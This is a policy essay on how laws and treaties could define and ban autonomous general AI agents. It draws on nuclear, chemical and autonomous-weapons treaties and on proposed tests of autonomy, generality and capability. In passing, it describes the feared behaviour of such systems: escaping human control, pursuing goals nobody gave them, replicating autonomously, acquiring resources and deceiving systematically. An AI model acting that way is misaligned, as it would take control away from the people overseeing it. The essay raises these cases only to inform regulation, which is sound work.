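# Defining prohibited autonomous general AI for treaties and statutes

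## What a legal ban on general AI agents has to define

Most laws on artificial intelligence (AI) allow people to build it but impose duties such as testing and record-keeping. Some also forbid particular uses. For example, the European Union's AI Act of 2024 generally bars schools and employers from using AI to track emotions. Newer proposals would ban general AI agents as a class, whatever their intended use. These are systems that can take on nearly any intellectual task and pursue a goal over many steps, choosing and carrying out actions themselves, at least as skillfully as a person. The proposals include a draft treaty and two bills of September 2026, one in the United States and one in the United Kingdom.

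Some proposals to ban general AI agents would keep other AI legal so that it can still do useful work. They would exempt narrow systems, which do one job, and verified systems, which come with a mathematical proof that their behaviour stays within a written specification. These exemptions make the law harder to draft than a ban on all AI, which would need only one definition, possibly a loose one. The law has to define both the prohibited and the protected systems, and every system has to fit exactly one of the definitions. If a system fits neither, its developers cannot know whether it is legal, and if it fits both, the law permits and prohibits it at the same time.

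The usual term for what a ban would prohibit is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) compares existing definitions of AGI and finds no agreement among them. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar proposed a test for a related idea, in which the machine has several months to turn $100,000 into $1 million. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a test in which the machine must enter an ordinary American home and make coffee. Software that ran a profitable company could pass Suleyman and Bhaskar's test but fail Wozniak's because it has no hands. *Unsocial Intelligence* traces the disagreement to values, meaning views about which abilities are worth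 having. If that is right, more research will not settle it. A legislature can settle it by choosing a definition, but it has to write that definition into the law.

### Models, systems and agents

What people call "an AI" has several parts, and a ban has to apply to at least one of them. The central part is the model, which contains billions of numbers called parameters or weights. Developers train the model by running a program that adjusts these numbers until the model predicts a very large body of data well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that process. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two decimal numbers. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually with far less compute than the original training.

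Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and read more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that the boundary between "model" and "system" is often unclear. They propose defining a model as the trained parameters and the architecture needed to run them, and a system as one or more models, an interface that takes in inputs and delivers outputs, and the configuration that connects the pieces. The small add-on that some kinds of fine-tuning produce is therefore part of the model, but an operator's standing instructions and a database the model consults are not. Recital 97 of the EU's AI Act also treats a model as a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface.

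On this account, an AI agent is always a system that combines a model with scaffolding, the software that gives the model tools and memory and calls it repeatedly. The scaffolding sends the model a goal and a record of events so far. The model returns its next action as text, such as a command to run or a web page to open. The scaffolding carries out the action, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. This loop continues until the model outputs that the task is finished or the budget runs out.

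Autonomy, the property that most worries supporters of a ban, depends partly on software that others can add later without changing the model. A ban on models therefore has to anticipate what others will build around them, while a ban on systems may catch an agent only after someone has assembled it. Courts already have to decide who is responsible for which part. Sun and colleagues describe a case in which a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chat app, of producing obscene material in September 2025. The court found them at fault, rather than the developer of the underlying model, because the app's own components had led the model to produce the material.

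### Rules, standards and proxies

Lawmakers can state a prohibition as a rule or as a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, explains that a rule's content is set before people act, while a standard's content is set afterwards, when a court or an agency judges what they did. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, gives the 65-mile-per-hour speed limit as an example of a rule, under which the car's speed alone decides the case. A duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard. In AI law, a ban on using more than a stated number of operations to train a model would be a rule, and a ban on building systems that endanger the public would be a standard.

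Lawmakers limit speed because it is associated with crashes and police can measure it, not because speed is harmful in itself. This makes speed a proxy, something measurable that stands in for the danger. Proxies cover some harmless cases and miss some dangerous ones. A speed limit is over-inclusive because it applies to a careful driver doing 70 on an empty road, and under-inclusive because it permits a drunk driver to do 60.

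Legal definitions also become outdated. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* (Maas, 2023) uses the term "governance misspecification" for cases in which technology changes until a legal term no longer fits its purpose. In the 1990s, American export controls covered "high-performance computers", with a threshold that began at 195 million theoretical operations per second. As computers got faster, officials had to revise the threshold six times within a decade, while the controls did less and less to keep computing power from the country's adversaries.

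A standard lets a court judge the danger itself using current knowledge, but it leaves people less certain about what is prohibited. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, points out that American courts can strike down a statute so vague that people of common intelligence have to guess at its meaning, and that EU law requires that people be able to know precisely what their obligations are. A worse problem is that courts apply a standard after someone has acted. These proposals are motivated by fear of a system that, in Schuett's summary of the literature, could permanently end humanity's influence over the future, and there might then be no court left to apply the standard.

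A statute can also set the outer boundary in words and let an agency fill in and revise the numbers. Sun and colleagues favour this arrangement because it keeps the law current without new legislation. But the agency could then move the line after a developer has planned a training run and before the run ends.

### Four demands on a definition

Schuett derives six requirements for legal definitions from higher law and good drafting practice. A definition should be neither over-inclusive nor under-inclusive. It should also be precise, understandable to non-experts, practicable (easy to apply with information that is usually available) and flexible enough to survive technical progress. Maas reports a further suggestion, that regulators should be able to tell whether a model falls under the definition before it is deployed, and ideally before it is built. For a ban, these criteria can be reduced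 to four requirements.

1. The definition applies before harm occurs. A homicide law can wait for a death. A ban on systems that "have escaped human control" would begin to apply at the moment when enforcement had become impossible.
2. A developer can tell in advance whether a planned system meets it. This is awkward for any definition in terms of ability, because developers learn much of what a model can do by testing the finished product.
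3. An inspector can check it. Sun and colleagues ask that each element of a legal definition correspond to something observable or documentable. An inspector who depends on the developer's word has checked nothing.
4. It is hard to evade. Renaming a product, splitting it in two or moving one component to another company should not take a system out of the forbidden class while leaving it as dangerous as before.

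A ban's definition should be easy to check, hard to evade and clear to developers, but these aims conflict. If the limit is an exact number, regulators can check it easily, but evaders can stay just under it. Broader wording closes that loophole, though it leaves honest developers unsure what is banned.

Whether generality can meet such demands is an open question. Schuett doubts it, expecting any definition of general intelligence to be "highly vague", and suggests that lawmakers instead define abilities that could lead to AGI. Schuett's example is recursive self-improvement, defined as "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance". Read literally, that definition covers a chess program that improves by playing against itself. Schuett's general remedy for over-inclusion is to combine elements, so that a law might cover only facial recognition systems that are used for law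 enforcement and rely on a particular training method. But a ban on general agents can't use the most useful of these elements, the application, because a general agent has no single one. Schuett did not test the expectation of vagueness against a worked-out definition of generality, and several now exist.

### One hundred legal definitions of AI

Existing law offers drafters little to copy. Weitzel's *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines how one hundred laws, national strategies and international agreements from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies define AI. Thirty-two contain no definition. The rest draw on a small set of elements, several of which would also appear in a ban on general agents.

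| Element | Texts that use it (of 100) | Weitzel's difficulty with it |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy or decision-making | 54 | A computer showing a photograph sets some two million pixels without an instruction from the user for each |
| A "system" | 48 | No text defines where one system ends and the next begins |
| Learning or adapting | 46 | Most texts do not separate models that keep learning after release from those that stop |
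| Likeness to human abilities | 36 | Human intelligence has no accepted definition either |
| Objectives | 33 | "Human-defined" objectives leave out a system that pursues other goals |
| Inference | 31 | A thermometer also derives a new statement from an input |

The most noticed finding is that a quarter of the jurisdictions use definitions that would cover a sundial. People design sundials using astronomy, so a sundial is an "engineered system", and it "infers" the hour from the angle of the sun. No judge would hold that a sundial is AI, and many of the texts are non-binding strategies or declarations, whose drafters had little reason to be careful. But if a definition relies on a judge's common sense to exclude such cases, developers can't tell from the text in advance what it covers.

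One of Weitzel's arguments goes too far. The recitals to the EU's AI Act are meant to exclude trivial programs by adding that inference by an AI system "transcends basic data processing". Weitzel answers with Alan Turing's result that a machine which only reads, writes and moves along a paper tape can carry out any computation, and concludes that even the largest language model is basic data processing in bulk. Each of the model's steps is basic, but the whole can still be recognizably different from a trivial program. The recital is weak because it contains no measure of how far beyond basic processing a program has to go. A ban on "highly capable" systems would have the same weakness unless its drafters supplied a measure.

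A ban also has to define where a system ends. If "system" means everything a product needs to work, and an app for hiring outdoor workers needs a weather app, then the weather app becomes part of a regulated hiring system, even though its makers may never have heard of the hiring app. The same logic would bring in much of the internet. A definition can also fail by covering only systems with "human-defined objectives", because it stops applying once a system pursues a goal that no person gave it, which is the case a ban exists to prevent. This is easy to fix by leaving out who sets the objectives, as the American standards agency NIST did when it wrote "a given set of objectives".

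Weitzel concludes that no universal definition is likely to work and that lawmakers should choose whether to err on the side of too broad or too narrow a definition. Weitzel recommends a broad definition for autonomous weapons, where a missed case could be disastrous, and a narrow one for telemarketing. Advocates of a ban on general agents would presumably want a broad definition too. But the extra systems it covers may be ones that the same law was meant to protect, so a ban with exemptions has less room for deliberate over-inclusion than a weapons law.

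### Six test systems

Vagueness and breadth are easiest to see when a definition is applied to cases, so we apply every definition from here on to the following six systems. Each is a type of system rather than a particular product, and its details stay the same throughout.

- The protein-structure predictor takes the sequence of amino acids that make up a protein and returns the three-dimensional shape into which the chain folds. It far outperforms people at this and does nothing else. A researcher decides what to do with the result.
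- The driverless car carries passengers through a mapped city with nobody at the wheel. It detects other road users, predicts their movements, and steers and brakes without asking anyone. Regulators in the United States and the EU already have a vocabulary for such vehicles, the six levels of driving automation set by the engineering body SAE International. This car is at Level 4, which means that it needs no human driver within its permitted area.
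- The leading general model without tools is one of the strongest models on the market at the end of 2026. A user types a question on law, medicine, mathematics or anything else, and the model writes an answer. It cannot open a web page, run a program or remember one conversation in the next.
- The same model as an agent has exactly the same parameters. Scaffolding gives it a web browser, a command line and files in which to keep notes. Its user sets a goal, such as rebuilding a large piece of software, and comes back several days later. In between, no person approves its steps.
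- The team of a thousand copies runs on a smaller model, whose training took a hundredth of the compute that the leading model's took. A single copy is clearly weaker than the leading model. Scaffolding splits a large task among the copies, passes messages between them, has some of them check the work of others and merges the results. One company operates the whole team.
- The power-grid controller adjusts the output of generators and opens and closes switches across a region, many times a minute, with no operator approving each command. Part of it is a trained model. Its engineers have proved that its commands keep voltage and frequency within stated limits, provided that the grid behaves as their mathematical description of it assumes.

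## How weapons treaties define what they prohibit

A ban could define the forbidden system by the disaster it might cause. Some campaigners do this when they call for a ban on any AI that could lead to human extinction. In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome*, posted on the forum LessWrong in September 2025, a technology lawyer argues that such a rule takes effect only after the harm, when nobody is left to enforce it. Laws in other dangerous fields apply earlier. American export law, for example, punishes a company for supplying restricted software without a licence, whatever the company intended. The lawyer thinks an AGI ban should likewise target precursors, meaning the inputs, abilities or lines of research that lead towards the banned system. The post's examples are the abilities to replicate autonomously, acquire resources at scale and deceive systematically.

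The word "could" makes the definition a prediction. Courts can rule on predictions before anyone is hurt, as they do when they convict someone of endangering others, but this one is hard to prove. Nobody would seriously call the driverless car a threat to the human species, but experts testifying about the leading general model, the same model as an agent, or the team of a thousand copies would contradict one another, and no inspection could settle who was right. The definition therefore gives developers and inspectors nothing to check. When a commenter objected that most actual proposals restrict computing power, the lawyer conceded that the original claim was too broad and applied mainly to advocacy.

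### Whether a ban can rely on fuzzy terms

In *What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, tsvibt (2024) asks how much the lack of a precise definition matters. Criminal law already relies on things nobody can observe directly, because whether a killing is murder depends on what the killer intended and believed. If a company were founded to build a nuclear bomb and blow up a city, the police would presumably shut it down well before it tried to smuggle uranium. tsvibt suggests, among other things, making it illegal to pay someone whose job description explicitly mentions making AGI. Even a ban that people could evade would slow the work, since researchers generally want to publish and to have society's approval. But a laboratory could claim to be making a general "scientist" that is good at thinking and bad at acting, so tsvibt says the definition would have to cover that too.

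The lawyer answers that mistakes in ordinary law do limited harm, even when they are tragic, as when a court confuses murder with manslaughter. The threat of prison for murder also deters people from acting close to the legal limit, whereas an AGI ban would probably copy the EU's AI Act and impose fines. Companies would then treat the fines as a cost of doing business and follow the wording of the rule while defeating its purpose, as multinationals do with tax law.

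Part of this answer concerns penalties, but a legislature can attach prison to a vague offence or a precise one. The tax example also supports the opposite conclusion, because tax codes are among the most detailed laws and companies avoid tax by studying the details. A commenter with experience of Japan's tax authority said that it instead keeps some lines ambiguous, publishes answers to companies' questions, and refuses to be bound by those answers when a company exploits them in bad faith. The lawyer replied that under such a system AI companies might move their most dangerous work to laxer countries.

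### What the nuclear numbers limit

The lawyer's main argument for precise thresholds is that nuclear treaties succeeded by banning concrete precursors: tests above zero yield, 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and delivery systems that carry 500 kg over 300 km. The primary texts support only part of this claim.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids states without nuclear weapons from making or acquiring them, or any "other nuclear explosive devices". It defines neither term and sets no weight limit. These states also accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) of all nuclear material in peaceful use. The IAEA's model for the inspection agreements, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), aims at the timely detection of diversion of "significant quantities" to weapons but gives no figure. The figures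 appear in the agency's safeguards glossary, IAEA (2022), whose foreword disclaims any legal status. The glossary defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a bomb. A state can lawfully own tonnes of plutonium under inspection but would break the treaty by building a bomb with 5 kg.

The 8 kg figure determines how often inspectors visit. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, and that if the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often. Member states would have to pay for the extra inspections, which makes the number politically sensitive. The legal test depends on purpose. VCDNP (2022), a Vienna research centre on non-proliferation, defines diversion as using material covered by a peaceful-use commitment for a prohibited purpose.

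The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has never entered into force, prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" but does not define an explosion. According to the American government's commentary, available as the Federation of American Scientists' *Article I*, US negotiators considered a definition unnecessary and probably problematic. Goldblat (1997) recounts that, without a definition, negotiators disagreed over whether the ban covered experiments that release small amounts of nuclear energy. The "zero yield" reading comes from the negotiating record, according to the Arms Control Association, and follows a proposal President Clinton made in August 1995. The United States also listed activities it would not count as explosions, including computer modelling and the laser ignition of millimetre-sized fuel pellets.

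The test ban contradicts the lawyer's account of precursors. It prohibits the explosion but leaves the steps before it legal. Negotiators considered banning preparations for a test too, but rejected the idea as unnecessary, "too difficult to define" and too costly to verify.

The missile figures come from the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement rather than a treaty, which seven governments set up in 1987 and which now has 35 members. Members agree to a strong presumption against exporting rockets or drones that can carry 500 kg at least 300 km, and each applies this through its own export law. They remain free to build such missiles for themselves. Drafters of AI rules could copy how the regime measures capability. A missile can fly further with a lighter load, so members judge it by the range and payload it could reach by trading one for the other, even if the seller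 advertises lower figures.

Some arms treaties use numbers to define what they ban. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 prohibited American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 km. Decades later the United States accused Russia of testing a missile beyond 500 km, and Russia said the missile's maximum range was 480 km. Because the limit was precise, they argued about the missile's range rather than the meaning of the treaty's words. The treaty collapsed in 2019.

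The two broadest nuclear bans use undefined terms, and the best-known numbers are used for inspection and trade control. The nuclear record therefore supports tsvibt's view on how to word the prohibition and the lawyer's view on how to police it.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

Chemical weapons are a closer parallel to AI than nuclear weapons are, because industry needs many of the substances that can also serve as weapons. Manufacturers make plastics with phosgene, which armies used to kill soldiers in the First World War. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, separates industrial uses from weapons uses in several steps.

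Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids states ever to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons. Article II defines these to include every toxic chemical, and every ingredient used to make one, unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose. Those purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical attack and law enforcement. The types and quantities held must also be consistent with the permitted purpose. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. Under it, chlorine is a chemical weapon when a military unit packs it into bombs, but not when a water company stores it to disinfect a city's supply.

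The Chemical Weapons Convention has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which states use to determine what to declare and inspectors use to determine where to look. Under the annex that contains them, the schedules do not define chemical weapons.

| Group | Example | Main limit or declaration threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: few or no peaceful uses | Sarin | A state may hold at most one tonne of all such chemicals, for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes |
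| Schedule 2: some commercial use | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both inks and mustard gas | Plants declare yearly amounts above 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical |
| Schedule 3: large-scale commercial use | Phosgene | Plants declare production above 30 tonnes a year |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | Many ordinary industrial products | Plants declare production above 200 tonnes a year, or 30 tonnes for a chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine |

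This arrangement works well for new weapons. When attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018, no schedule listed it, but the ban had covered it from the time someone made it for use as a weapon. Member states added Novichok agents to Schedule 1 in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020.

The criterion also fails in borderline cases. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an aerosol of fentanyl-like drugs into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and more than 120 hostages died. States disagreed for years over whether "law enforcement" covered such drugs, and decided only in 2021 that their use as aerosols did not qualify. *Bond v. United States* (2014) showed the opposite problem, a definition that covers too much. Federal prosecutors had used the American statute implementing the convention against a woman who spread irritant chemicals on a rival's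 door handle and letterbox, causing a minor burn. The statute's wording covered her conduct, so the US Supreme Court had to read it narrowly to exclude the case.

If an AI law copied the criterion literally, it would prohibit none of the six test systems, since all of them serve peaceful purposes. But supporters of an AI ban fear what a general agent might do, regardless of what its makers intended. Drafters of the nuclear test ban faced a similar problem with "peaceful" nuclear explosions, which China wanted to keep legal. Because any nuclear explosion can yield military benefits, the treaty bans weapon tests and "any other nuclear explosion", whatever its purpose.

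An AI law could also base its definition on the product's purpose, or it could use what the developer was trying to build. The companies behind the agent and the thousand-copy team plainly intend broad, unsupervised action. The model without tools is harder to classify, for the reason tsvibt gave. The convention's phrase about types and quantities helps here because it lets an inspector compare a stated aim with physical and documentary evidence. For example, a company that says it is building a protein-structure predictor has no reason to train it on millions of examples of someone operating a computer.

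### The dispute over autonomous weapons

Diplomats have also tried to define a weapon by what it does without people. Since 2017, a UN group of government experts has worked on lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus. The group's draft of 18 December 2025, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), describes such a system as an integrated combination of weapons and other technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention in those tasks.

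An earlier version of the definition used only "select and engage". *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, lists the word "identify" among the most debated issues of the September 2025 session. Each added verb can narrow the category. If a weapon must identify, select and engage to be covered, the definition excludes a weapon whose operator does the identifying, even if the weapon then chooses whom to attack. Reaching Critical Will reported that, for 2026, the chair restored "identify", added a subparagraph meant to prevent that narrowing, and removed a passage defining "lethal".

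Delegates then argued over how much human choice takes a weapon out of the category. In a United Nations transcript of the 2026 talks, the chair explains that an exception for a "specific group of targets" applies when the people planning the attack have picked out the group themselves, such as a particular military formation. It doesn't apply when they name a class of target and the system decides which objects belong to it. The same question arises when a user sets a goal for an AI agent and lets the agent choose the steps.

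In November 2026 the convention's review conference had to decide whether to start treaty negotiations. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), which is sympathetic to a treaty, reports that a clear majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Russia objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and the conference agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also reports that the text left open whether future measures would be legally binding. A year earlier, Liu's *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) had still listed the definition among the main disagreements. In Løvold's account, the dispute by the last night in Geneva was over whether to negotiate rules at all, which a better-worded definition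 could not have resolved.

Without its reference to weapons, the UN formula would ban any system that carries out its task with no human intervention. That would cover the agent and the thousand-copy team, but also the driverless car and the power-grid controller. The protein predictor and the model without tools would remain legal. The word "weapon" excludes cars and power grids from the UN text, so a ban on general agents would need some other element to exclude them.

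### What carries over to software

A statute on general agents could copy the chemical convention's layers. It could prohibit the agents in broad words, require developers to declare projects above certain numerical thresholds, and let an agency set those thresholds. A company that stayed just below a threshold would avoid some paperwork but would still be subject to the ban, so it would gain less by gaming the threshold. The broad wording would leave the usual uncertainty about what it covers. A regulator could also follow the missile regime's practice and judge a model by what it could do with tools and modest changes, instead of by the form in which its developer sells it.

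The accounting used for nuclear material would not work for AI models themselves. IAEA inspectors compare what enters and leaves a facility and report any material unaccounted for. This works because plutonium removed from a store is missing from the inventory. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the accounts still balance. Limits on quantity also fail, because anyone with one copy can make a thousand.

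The schedules work because a chemical such as sarin has a fixed molecular structure, which a laboratory can recognize regardless of who made it. A model's file has no comparable feature that shows what the model can do, and fine-tuning or new scaffolding can change what it does after an inspector has examined it. The test ban could leave "explosion" undefined partly because instruments can detect most nuclear explosions from far away. A training run that produces a general agent gives off no comparable signal. But it does need chips, buildings and electricity, which inspectors can count or measure, so some proposals treat computing power as AI's counterpart to fissile material.

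## Autonomy, generality and intelligence as a three-part test

The UN's formula for autonomous weapons tests only for autonomy, apart from the word "weapon". In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, proposes testing for generality and intelligence as well. He reads AGI as "autonomous general intelligence". In his view, risk rises as a system combines more of these three properties, and the worst risks come from systems that are high in all three.

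Aguirre objects to the usual phrase, "human-level AI", for two reasons. People differ so much at any kind of mental work that there is no single human level. A machine can also be far better than people at arithmetic but worse at abstract reasoning, so one level cannot describe it. A contract between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly avoided these problems by defining AGI as AI that can earn about $100 billion in profits, which is at least measurable.

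An appendix to the essay says when each property counts as strong.

- Strong autonomy means that a system performs, "or can easily be made to perform", tasks of many steps or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight. Driverless cars and financial trading bots have it. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, does not.
- Strong generality means a wide scope, success at tasks for which nobody deliberately trained the system, and a significant ability to learn new ones. GPT-4 has it, and so does MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that learns to play games. Driverless cars and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, do not.
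- Strong intelligence means matching human experts at the tasks the system does best and, for a general model, across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold, MuZero and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 have it. GPT-4 does not.

Aguirre also sorts AI into levels, describing them as points on continuous spectra.

| Level | Meaning | Aguirre's examples in early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI | Trained for one task or family of tasks | Chess programs, AlphaFold |
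| Tool AI | Enhances human abilities under guaranteed control | Advanced coding assistants, research tools |
| General-purpose AI | Adapts to many tasks, including some outside its training | GPT-4, MuZero |
| Human-competitive | General, at average human level and sometimes above | o1, Claude 3.5 |
| Expert-competitive | General, at expert level on most tasks, with limited autonomy | Possibly o3 with tools, in some fields |
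| Full AGI | Does roughly all human intellectual tasks alone, at or beyond expert level | None |
| Superintelligence | Outperforms the combined expertise of humanity | None |

Full AGI is a much higher standard than strength in autonomy, generality and intelligence. No person meets it, since it requires the combined abilities of a large group of top experts. A system that works alone and matches experts in many fields, but not most, would be strong in all three properties and still fall short of full AGI. A statute would have to specify which standard it uses.

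### Tiers, liability and compute caps

A developer's duties depend on how many of the three properties are strong. Several duties involve a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe.

| Risk tier | Systems | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on risk and use |
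| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case that bounds the risk of major harm, and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | The authority's approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees the bound, plus features such as a kill switch nobody can remove |
| RT-4 | Above either compute cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The caps are 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running a model, and they would stay until an international agreement lifted them. Developers would have to report anything above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. Aguirre estimates that a model like GPT-4 needs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second to handle text as fast as a person does. The running cap is at least ten thousand times higher than that, but reasoning models use far more computation. Aguirre roughly estimates that o3 would have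 needed about 10²⁰ FLOP per second to solve a set of abstract puzzles at human speed.

Aguirre calls compute a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. He expects caps at this level to stop runaway superintelligence but probably not a dangerous AGI. The caps would also become less effective as the compute needed for a given performance falls. In image recognition, according to a study Aguirre cites, it has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year, a rate that would reduce it about a hundredfold in five years.

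Only the compute caps prohibit anything outright. Aguirre wants prohibitions to have precise definitions and admits that hard lines around AGI are difficult to draw, so he uses the three-part test to determine who needs a licence. The Chemical Weapons Convention takes the opposite approach, banning weapons in broad terms and using numerical thresholds to determine what states must declare. RT-3 might still work as a ban in practice, because its safety case has to guarantee a limit on risk, and Aguirre says formal proofs of a program's behaviour currently work only for short programs and simple properties.

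Because regulation takes years, Aguirre would start by changing liability. Normally a victim has to show that a developer was at fault. For systems that combine all three properties, the developer would be strictly liable, which means liable regardless of fault, as people who keep wild animals are. Liability would also be joint and several, so everyone responsible for the product would be liable and they would divide the damages among themselves. Executives could face personal liability for gross negligence and, in the worst cases, criminal penalties. A judge could order a developer to stop a dangerous training run.

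A developer would escape strict liability by showing that a system is weak, narrow, passive or guaranteed safe, or that it stays at or below a tenth of the compute caps. Each of these safe harbours requires a safety case that an agency or an accredited auditor approves, except the compute one, which requires only credible estimates. The burden of proof therefore falls on the developer, who has the most information. But damages come after the harm, and Aguirre concedes that liability is the wrong tool for preventing large-scale risks.

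### What Tool AI includes

Aguirre wants industry to build systems outside the triple overlap. The safest have only one of the three properties: a bot that bids in auctions is autonomous, a small language model is general, and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is highly capable. Systems with two properties are more useful and riskier. Aguirre compares AGI to a pet tiger and a tool to a chainsaw, which can also hurt its owner but isn't inherently unsafe.

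A composite system that is both highly general and highly capable can also count as Tool AI if none of its parts comes close to AGI and people keep strict control of the whole. Strict control means that people make the key decisions and that any autonomous part comes with a guarantee. Aguirre defines a guarantee as a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe that number.

Whether a system counts as Tool AI depends partly on how people use it, so the same model could qualify at one company and not at another.

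### Who sets an agent's autonomy

Calling a system an "agent" does not establish how autonomous it is. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, find no standard definition, and note that OpenAI emphasizes accomplishing tasks independently while Anthropic emphasizes models that direct their own processes and use of tools. Graded scales look more promising. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) cites the SAE driving levels as evidence that a scale of automation can serve as a basis for regulation. However, carmakers sell a complete product for one known task, which is rarely true of AI agent developers.

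Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapt the levels of driving automation to AI agents in general. At A.0, a system does only what its principal (the person or body it works for) dictates. At A.3, it does most tasks independently but needs input for critical decisions. At A.4, it works alone in certain circumstances, and at A.5 it needs no oversight. They place a Waymo driverless car at A.4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools at A.3.

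*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), grades an agent's autonomy by the user's role. The user is an operator at level 1, a collaborator at level 2, a consultant at level 3, an approver at level 4, and at level 5 an observer who can only watch the logs and press an emergency off-switch. Their example is an agent with a fixed model and fixed tools, asked for a report on generative AI's effect on the American economy. At level 1 the user plans the work and the agent suggests search terms. At level 4 the agent does the research and asks only for things like a password or approval of the report's format. At level 5 it simply delivers the report. Since the model is the same at every level, they conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability.

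Products on the market vary in the same way. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) graded 30 agents on the five-level scale in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, using public documents rather than tests. Within a single product, ordinary chat can run at level 1 and a "deep research" function at levels 3 to 5. Platforms for building business agents run at levels 1 and 2 while helping someone design an agent, but the finished agent often runs at levels 3 to 5, starting work when an email arrives or a database changes. The business decides how much a person supervises the agent, and the company that trained the model may never find out. Individual users change the level too. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users of the coding agent move towards approving actions automatically, although they also interrupt it more often.

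A statute that borrowed one of these scales would have to specify which one, because their levels are numbered differently. Staufer and colleagues treat Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's A.3 as equivalent to level 2 on the other scale. The statute would also have to specify that the user is human, because Feng and colleagues allow the user to be another AI agent. A member of the thousand-copy team that asked another copy for approval would therefore rate as less autonomous, even though no person was involved. Feng and colleagues also warn that an agent that needs one simple approval to do something dangerous is about as risky as one that needs none.

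Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. A change of tools or environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would have to renew it. To determine the level, evaluators would first run the agent on a set of tasks without help, then gradually add human involvement until its success rate passed a threshold. Its level would depend on the least help it needed to pass. An inspector could carry out this test, but the result depends on the tasks. The same agent might reach level 5 on easy tasks and level 2 on hard ones, so the test measures capability as well as design.

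### How many domains make a system general

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also grade generality, from G.1 to G.5. G.1 covers a single task, G.2 a set of closely related tasks such as board games, and G.3 several domains that draw on different mental abilities. G.4 covers most human cognitive domains, and G.5 covers all of them. They place the Waymo car at G.2 and both ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 at G.3.

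Drafters must list the subjects before anyone can count a "majority" of them. They could list medicine as one entry or fifty, and the more finely they split it, the closer a system that is good at medicine and little else would come to a majority. MMLU, a well-known test of general knowledge, covers 57 academic subjects, but another committee could have divided the same knowledge into 20 or 200.

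Aguirre avoids counting by asking whether a system succeeds at tasks outside its deliberate training. A developer could escape that element by deliberately training on everything. Aguirre's examples are also hard to reconcile, because MuZero counts as strongly general and a driverless car as narrow, yet a game-playing program would probably sit at G.2 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, the same level as the driverless car. MuZero is also strong in intelligence, so it falls in RT-2, and its developer would have to register it with the government before training it.

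### Which people are the yardstick

It is hard to set separate thresholds for generality and intelligence. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel quote a 2024 definition by Morris and colleagues of generality as the range of tasks at which a system reaches a target level of performance. Let G(q) be the share of listed domains in which a system outperforms a fraction q of skilled adults. G(q) cannot increase as q rises. Suppose a model beats the median skilled adult in 50 of 57 subjects and the 90th percentile in 20. Then G(0.5) is about 88% and G(0.9) about 35%, so whether the model covers a majority of subjects depends on q. A statute would have to set q and the minimum share together, and specify the domains and the group of skilled adults.

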